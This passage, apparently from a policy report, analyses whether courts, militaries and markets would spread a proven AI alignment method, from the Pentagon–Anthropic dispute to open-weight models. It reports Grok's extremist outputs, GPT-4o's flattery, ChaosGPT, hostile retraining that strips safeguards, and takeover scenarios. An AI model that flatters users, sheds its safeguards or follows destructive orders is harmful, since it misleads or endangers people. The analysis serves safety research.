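OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, which greatly enlarged the boycott of ChatGPT. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) calls these conditions functionally identical to Anthropic's. It also reports that OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, not on aircraft or drones.

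The conditions may be less similar than they sound. Altman said that the Pentagon already reflected both principles "in law and policy", and a promise to follow existing law leaves the Pentagon free to do anything lawful. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer.

Google signed a contract too, despite a letter of protest from 600 employees. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* relays the criticism that the contract's wording is so vague the Pentagon can do whatever it wants. xAI also took a softer line than Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic-Pentagon feud escalates* (2026). Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and he seems to have been largely right.

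### Which kind of safety the Pentagon rejected

Of the three things an alignment method might deliver, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for one, misuse safeguards, and asked for more of another, operator control. It objected to Anthropic's limits on what Pentagon personnel could do with Claude. Nobody had offered it a technique for keeping AI systems under control, so it had not rejected one.

Michael's memo justifying the designation suggests that he would like such a technique. He warned that a model might drift from its original behaviour, contain hidden biases or back doors, or change during a battle. Lin found little support for applying these fears to Anthropic in particular, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But that means the same risks apply to every model the Pentagon buys, and a proven method would address some of them.

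A proven alignment method might also have narrowed the dispute. One of Anthropic's two remaining restrictions, on autonomous warfare, rested largely on reliability, since Amodei said Claude wasn't ready for it. If he could have shown that Claude reliably followed a commander's orders and recognised when it was unsure of a target, he would have had less reason to insist on that restriction. His objection to surveillance would mostly have remained, because a model that obeys perfectly would be a better tool for watching people.

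The dispute could still discourage safety work. Anthropic says the designation lost it billions of dollars in business, although the majority noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. Another supplier might decide not to tell the Pentagon that a model isn't ready for some task. If so, the Pentagon would learn less about the faults that a proven method is supposed to prevent.

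The Pentagon also wanted Claude's abilities badly enough to keep using it. It relied on Anthropic's models during the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays. According to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using Mythos in April. Mythos is Anthropic's model for finding software weaknesses.

### Grok's contract

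The Pentagon's purchase from xAI is stronger evidence against the idea that military buyers will insist on control. On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that a change to the software and instructions around the model had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. On 14 July the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's.

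xAI said it had not intended Grok's behavior, so the episode was a failure of control as well as offensive. A bank about to sign with xAI that week would probably have postponed the announcement. The Pentagon may have negotiated most of the deal beforehand, and it could test a separate version before relying on it for anything important. The $200 million was also a maximum, not a payment. The episode therefore shows only that a very public failure did not stop the Pentagon from starting a relationship with a supplier. It does not show whether the Pentagon would let a model with that record control weapons.

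### Why few victims can sue

The American government can be sued only when it consents, a rule called sovereign immunity. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over injuries caused by careless federal employees. The act doesn't allow punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has held that it doesn't allow strict liability either. Gabriel Weil's proposal would therefore not apply to the Pentagon unless Congress changed the law.

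The act also has several exceptions, including the discretionary-function exception, which bars lawsuits over decisions that involve judgement about public policy. If officials decided that a proven method would delay an urgent weapon too much, a court would probably treat that as such a decision. The exception doesn't protect an employee who ignores a specific mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because officials had allegedly licensed it without the test data that the rules required. A Pentagon rule requiring the method would therefore make some lawsuits easier, which gives officials a small reason to merely recommend the method.

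Soldiers have even fewer options. The Supreme Court decided in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The decision also barred the claim of a soldier who said an army surgeon had left a towel in his abdomen. A soldier hurt in training by an AI weapon that misidentified its target would normally be unable to sue the government either.

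That person could try to sue the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the father of a Marine pilot did so after his son drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court created a defence for military contractors that meet three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
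3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A developer's liability for omitting a proven alignment method would then depend largely on the Pentagon's specification. If the Pentagon approved a precise design without the method and knew the danger, the developer would not be liable for leaving it out. The defence would fail if the specification required the method and the developer omitted it. A developer selling the Pentagon its ordinary commercial model would have a weaker claim to the defence, because the government had not chosen the design.

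In the earlier example, a method costing $1 billion saved a developer with $250 billion at stake an expected $1.25 billion a year in damages. If half of that saving came from military systems covered by the contractor defence, the method would save the developer only $625 million, less than its cost, and the developer would refuse it.

Foreign victims have little chance of compensation through American courts. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some of their families sued the government and the makers of the ship's air defence system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), largely because the attack was part of a combat operation. The United States later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal responsibility. Judges have since disagreed about how far the government's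 protection from claims over combat extends to contractors.

Secrecy can defeat an otherwise viable legal claim. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The government said the plane had carried secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. Victims of a military AI accident would need the model, its training records and the orders it had received as evidence, and most of these would be secret.

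Insurers have no more influence than courts. The federal government generally bears its own losses instead of buying insurance, and a central fund, not the Pentagon's budget, normally pays court awards under the Tort Claims Act. The Pentagon can also promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, so the contractor may not need much insurance.

### Would armed forces adopt the method anyway?

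Commanders have a reason to want AI weapons that follow orders even without the threat of lawsuits. A weapon that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition, may kill their own troops and could start a war they didn't want. Armed forces suffer many of these losses themselves, so a weapon that disobeys is a much bigger problem for them than a model that harms a stranger is for the company that made it.

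During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust it, and it recommended more human control. This supports the view that generals want weapons that obey, though the recommendation came only after the Pentagon had used the system in battle.

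American rules already require some of what a proven method would provide. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows them but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Engineers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and the weapons must stop or get instructions from an operator when they can't carry out an attack as the commander intended. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A method that made the tests more convincing would help a weapon pass these reviews.

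But the deputy defence secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. In 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. In a section of his January 2026 memo on AI, he rejected "Utopian Idealism". He might still accept an alignment method that worked, but he may have fewer people able to tell whether it did.

Chinese officials say they want control too. A government position paper in 2021 called for weapons that use AI to remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements fit what armies ordinarily want, which is weapons they can control, and the Chinese leadership has an additional reason to worry about anything in the armed forces that might not follow its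 orders.

They are also easy to make, and outsiders can't check whether China's weapons match them. "Controllable" in Chinese technology policy often means free from foreign suppliers, which is close to what Michael wanted when he complained about Anthropic. At United Nations talks, China has defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it starts. A state could comply with a ban on such weapons and still build ones that operate almost entirely on their own.

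Rivalry could make a government reject a method it would otherwise value. Suppose the method cuts the yearly chance of a $200 billion accident from 2% to 1%, which saves an expected $2 billion, but delays a new weapon by a year. If ministers believe the delay adds a 5% chance of losing a conflict that would cost the country $100 billion, they would see it as an expected cost of $5 billion and refuse the method. If the rival accepted the same delay, neither side would gain an advantage, and both would be better off using the method. But each would have to believe the other was using it, and military secrecy makes that very hard to confirm.

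The civilian market may provide some protection. Armed forces now buy models from companies that also sell to banks and hospitals. If those companies built a proven method into all their training, a military version would probably inherit it. Judging by Claude Gov, other safeguards would not carry over so easily. The commercial Claude has monitors that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, whereas the monitor on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. A method that depended on the developer watching the model would therefore be unlikely to work on a secret network.

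### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They are probably the best precedent for a military safety technology that clearly worked and that no court or insurer demanded. In December 1960, American congressmen touring NATO bases found nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with only one American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. A weapons laboratory developed a coded lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the Pentagon to fit such locks to American nuclear weapons in Europe.

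The order came only 18 months after the visit, but fitting locks to the rest of the arsenal took much longer. Many officers disliked the locks because they feared that a lost code or a faulty switch would disable a weapon when they needed it, much as Katsas fears that Claude will fail to engage. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that they wouldn't slow anyone down. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. The BBC reported in 2007 that British air force crews had armed some nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock until the late 1990s.

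The comparison is a little unfair to soldiers. The locks limited what officers and allies could do with the weapons they held, and those same people had to accept the locks. In that respect the locks resemble Anthropic's usage limits more than a method for operator control, which would give officers more power over their weapons. Officers might well welcome such a method, but they would be less enthusiastic about the part that prevented rare catastrophes if it also made the weapon slower or more likely to refuse an order.

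The locks spread because a president could order them and a few members of Congress had seen the problem when they visited an airfield. They would learn less from a similar visit about AI, since nobody can judge a model's training by touring a site.

### Helping a rival to be safe

Everyone gains if a rival's nuclear weapons can't go off by accident, so American officials publicised the idea of the locks in the early 1960s, partly hoping the Soviet Union would copy it. They were more reluctant to share the details. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not give it the locks, because the designs could have revealed too much about American warheads. Pakistani officials feared that American equipment would contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

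In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether a state shares safety technology with a rival depends on the technology as well as on relations between the two governments. A country can pass on a simple safety device by explaining the idea, but a complex one may require engineers from both sides to work together, which exposes more secrets and needs trust built over years.

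A proven alignment method might be easy to publish if it were a short recipe. But if it depended on thousands of details in how a company trains its largest models, sharing it could also teach a rival how to build more capable ones. Operator control would also make an enemy's drones and hacking agents work better, whereas the locks made a bomb safer without making it more useful in a war. A government that discovered the method first might therefore use it in its own weapons and classify it.

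## Open-weight models, hobbyists and criminals

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone with a suitable computer can run the model in private, alter it and pass it on. That includes people whom customers, courts and insurers hardly affect.

Publishing a model's weights has advantages. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a developer, and the developer can't withdraw or change the hospital's copy. Researchers can study an open model in ways they can't study a closed one. But these advantages exist because the developer has given up control of the model, and several of the pressures that might spread a proven alignment method depend on that control.

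### What publishers give up

In April 2025 OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran the model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it could not recall those copies or make anyone install the new one.

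If a developer proves an alignment method in 2028, it can retrain the models it runs and move every customer to the retrained versions. Copies of open models that people downloaded in 2027 will stay as they are. They will gradually fall behind newer models, but they will still be able to do whatever damage they could do before.

A publisher also can't see what people do with downloaded copies or ban anyone from using them. It may supply filters with the model, but users can turn them off. Downloads are usually free, so a dissatisfied user has no subscription to cancel.

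Common open-source licences, such as the MIT licence, provide software "as is" and disclaim liability for any harm it does. A third party injured by the model could still sue, but would first have to find out whom to sue. Casper and colleagues point out that several people in different countries often modify an open model in turn, so it can be hard to tell who introduced a fault.

### Publishers answer to customers too

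Most of the leading open models come from companies that also sell access to them. The Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek advertise prices for running their models for customers. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models. These companies have reputations, business customers and regulators at home, so a model that deleted its users' files would cost them sales even if most people had downloaded it for free.

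But publishers have to share the profits from a better model with their competitors. Suppose a method costs $100 million a year and adds $150 million a year to the profit from running a model for paying customers. A closed developer earns all of that, so it adopts the method. If a publisher handles only 40% of the paid use of its model, it earns $60 million, and other hosting companies earn the rest without paying for the method. The publisher would lose $40 million a year, so it might leave the method out or keep the aligned version to itself.

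If a publisher adopts the method, everyone who builds on its weights gets the benefit at no extra cost. Outsiders may also be able to check the publisher's claim. Casper and colleagues describe early research on "proof of training", which uses cryptography to show that a developer trained a model by a particular process, without revealing everything about it. If this worked for the largest models, a bank could choose an aligned open model without trusting the publisher or sending an auditor.

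Publishers have been less careful about misuse. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing, before release, how dangerous hostile retraining made it. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not block requests for help with cyber-attacks. This is weaker evidence about alignment, because a paying customer wants a model that obeys but may not mind if it would also obey criminals.

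### Liability for published weights

Some publishers may be exempt from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. According to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A student who uploads an altered model would probably be exempt, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service would find it harder to call the release non-commercial.

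Some open-weight models may not be free software in the directive's sense, because their licences restrict what people can do with them. A publisher could still argue that a file of weights is only information. Under the directive's text, published by Lexaris, software is a product but information is not, and the examples of information include e-books and "the mere source code of software". A victim could answer that the weights work like software once a computer runs them.

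Publishers can also argue that someone else altered the model. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, so a firm that retrained an open model and sold it would be responsible for the result. American courts also tend to excuse a manufacturer when a later change to its product caused the injury, though in some states the manufacturer is still liable if it should have foreseen the change. A publisher of open weights would struggle to use this defence in those states, since it releases the weights partly so that people can alter the model.

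If a publisher left out a proven alignment method, a victim could argue that the model was defective from the start, whatever anyone did to it later. But victims already have trouble proving that a method would probably have prevented their injury. If someone had altered the model, they would also have to prove that the method would have survived the changes.

### Safeguards that survive alteration

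Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download it can remove that training. Researchers have tried to develop safeguards that are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of new safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but when other researchers test them, the best fail after several hundred. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

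*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 fairly small open models, including five with extra defences against alteration. For every model, at least one kind of alteration made it much more willing to help with harmful requests while preserving at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

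The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also worked with small models and a single subject. Another team had less success with a version of filtering on gpt-oss, so the results seem to depend on the details of the method. Filtering may do little against hacking, because attacking a computer takes much of the same knowledge as defending it.

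Filtering training data is less likely to make alignment last than to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for knowledge of whole scientific fields but not for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Alignment is also a tendency. A developer can leave virology out of the training data, but a capable model will still know some ways to disobey.

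Most people who download a model have no reason to remove operator control and are more likely to damage it by accident. Hossain and colleagues note that even well-meant retraining can weaken a model's safeguards. Someone who teaches an open model to write legal letters might damage its alignment in the same way, and would probably not notice if the model behaved differently only in rare, dangerous situations. A proven method for open models would therefore have to survive ordinary retraining, which is easier than surviving a determined attacker.

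### What hobbyists and criminals want

Few hobbyists could train a capable model from scratch, so hobbyists mostly start with models that companies publish. They benefit from a proven alignment method without extra work if the company used one, but have little reason to add it themselves if the company didn't.

People have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Many probably had harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or testing the security of their own networks. But some people do reckless things for amusement. In 2023 someone set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It failed, but better operator control would only have made it follow that instruction more faithfully.

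Criminals have at least as much use for operator control as honest businesses do. A fraudster wants an agent to send stolen money to the right account, and an extortionist wants one that won't reveal who is giving it orders. But they don't want misuse safeguards. If a proven method provided only operator control, they would use it, especially if it were built into a model they could download for free.

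Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Researchers have also found open models retrained for malicious tasks. It is hard to know how much crime depends on open models, because nobody can monitor private copies. The developer of a closed model can study how criminals use its service, but not what they do after switching to a downloaded model.

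Michael Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. He thinks that much alignment work brings dangerous capabilities closer without making the world less vulnerable to them. This is a fair objection to the expectation that a proven method would solve misuse.

A method could still prevent some disasters that criminals don't intend. A gang that wants to lock one company's files doesn't want its AI agent to shut down every hospital that uses the same software, since that would draw far more police attention. If the same training kept the agent under its operator's control and prevented catastrophes, the gang would have no reason to separate the two. The method would not stop someone who wanted to shut down the hospitals.

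### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are only a short way behind the best closed ones. If they were many years behind, it might not matter much whether the people who run them used a proven method. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the most capable open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

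The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trail the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been among the best models at hacking of its time.

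In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability. British and American evaluators found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had already judged GLM-5.2 to be far behind them. Open models have also become useful for ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

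These estimates measure different abilities, so the larger figure from October doesn't show that the gap has grown. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. In one informal comparison that also used private tests, the public ones appeared to understate the lag by almost half. AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders.

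Even so, if only closed developers adopted a proven method, within a year anyone could probably download a model that was about as capable but built without it.

### One developer without the method

Suppose 20 developers can build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 95% chance of adopting a proven method. The chance that at least one does not is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If each developer has a 99% chance of adopting the method, the chance that at least one doesn't is still 18%. To get that chance below 1%, each developer would have to be about 99.95% likely to adopt it. Market pressure that works on almost every developer may therefore leave a large chance that at least one doesn't adopt the method.

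A developer without the method won't necessarily cause a disaster. If each developer that skipped it had a 10% chance of causing one, the total risk from the 20 developers would be about 10% at the lower adoption rate and 2% at the higher one. These figures might fall further, depending on what everyone else could do about a dangerous system.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers whether powerful AIs that work as intended could protect people from ones that don't. He expects them to fail in many scenarios, because attacking may be easier than defending and people may not trust their own AIs enough to give them the freedom to respond. The defenders may also lack resources, and they may have to stop a dangerous system before anyone builds it.

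Byrnes doubts that better computer security, international agreements or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options are drastic. Someone could forcibly prevent everyone from building AGI, or build AIs that defend people without waiting for permission. After a first catastrophe, governments might accept defences on an enormous scale. Byrnes thinks none of these is likely. If he is right, people who used a proven method would have safe systems but could still be harmed by systems built without it.

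*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similarly grim conclusion for a different reason. It predicts that alignment will mostly work, and that developers will use it to build AIs that follow orders. As more people get such AIs, one person may order an attack before the others can respond. More ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the first attacker would tend to be one of the least ethical. In this scenario, the disaster happens even though everybody has adopted the method, because the attacker's AI follows orders as designed.

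A commenter objected that if striking first could defeat everyone else, a responsible group could strike first to stop dangerous AIs from spreading. The author accepted this but thought responsible people might delay until a strike would be much bloodier. After further discussion, the author thought a handful of governments with powerful AIs could probably coexist for a while, as nuclear powers have.

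### Why the risk may be smaller

The 64% figure assumes that developers decide independently, but they don't. Suppose one law determines what all 20 do, and it has a 95% chance of working. Each developer is still 95% likely to adopt the method, but the chance that at least one doesn't falls to 5%. Shared customers, insurers or safety standards would have a similar but weaker effect.

Developers can also influence one another in the opposite direction. If 19 of them accept a delay to use the method, the last has more to gain by refusing it. In the extreme case, exactly one always refuses, and each developer has a 5% chance of being that one. Even when each developer is 95% likely to adopt the method, the risk that at least one refuses can therefore be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on whether the pressure to adopt is shared or rivals profit from each other's caution.

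There may also be fewer than 20 developers, because training the largest models is an enormous industrial project that a prankster or a gang can't carry out. With five developers, each with a 95% chance of using the method, the chance that at least one doesn't use it falls to 23%. But others may be able to come close without the largest budget. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its model with less than a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Moonshot then published the weights, so people who could never have afforded to train the model could use it.

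Companies that supply computing power could refuse to serve developers who don't use the method. This would work best on training, which needs thousands of specialised chips in one place for months. It could also limit who can run the largest open models, which need more powerful computers than most people own. A cloud company could run only models with proof that their developers used the method, and a chip maker could demand the same proof from its biggest customers. Neither has much reason to do this unless a law or its customers require it, because it would lose business.

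Price alone won't keep people from using these models. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models. Hosting sites can remove models, but Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face struggles to find the ones that break its rules among the many it hosts. Removing a model makes it harder to get but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

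Some people think a few unaligned systems would be tolerable if the aligned ones were more numerous and powerful. A country can survive some criminals if its police and courts mostly work, and AIs with selfish aims might obstruct one another as often as they cooperated. This argument seems reasonable for theft and fraud, where one crime does limited damage, but less convincing for an engineered disease, because one release could kill people everywhere before the police found out who was responsible.

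The lag between closed and open models, four to seven months on AISI's figures, gives defenders some time to prepare. The owners of the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses in software before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Software companies can often fix a weakness within days of learning about it and send the repair to millions of computers. But even with half a year's warning, a hospital may keep an old scanner for a decade because replacing it costs too much.
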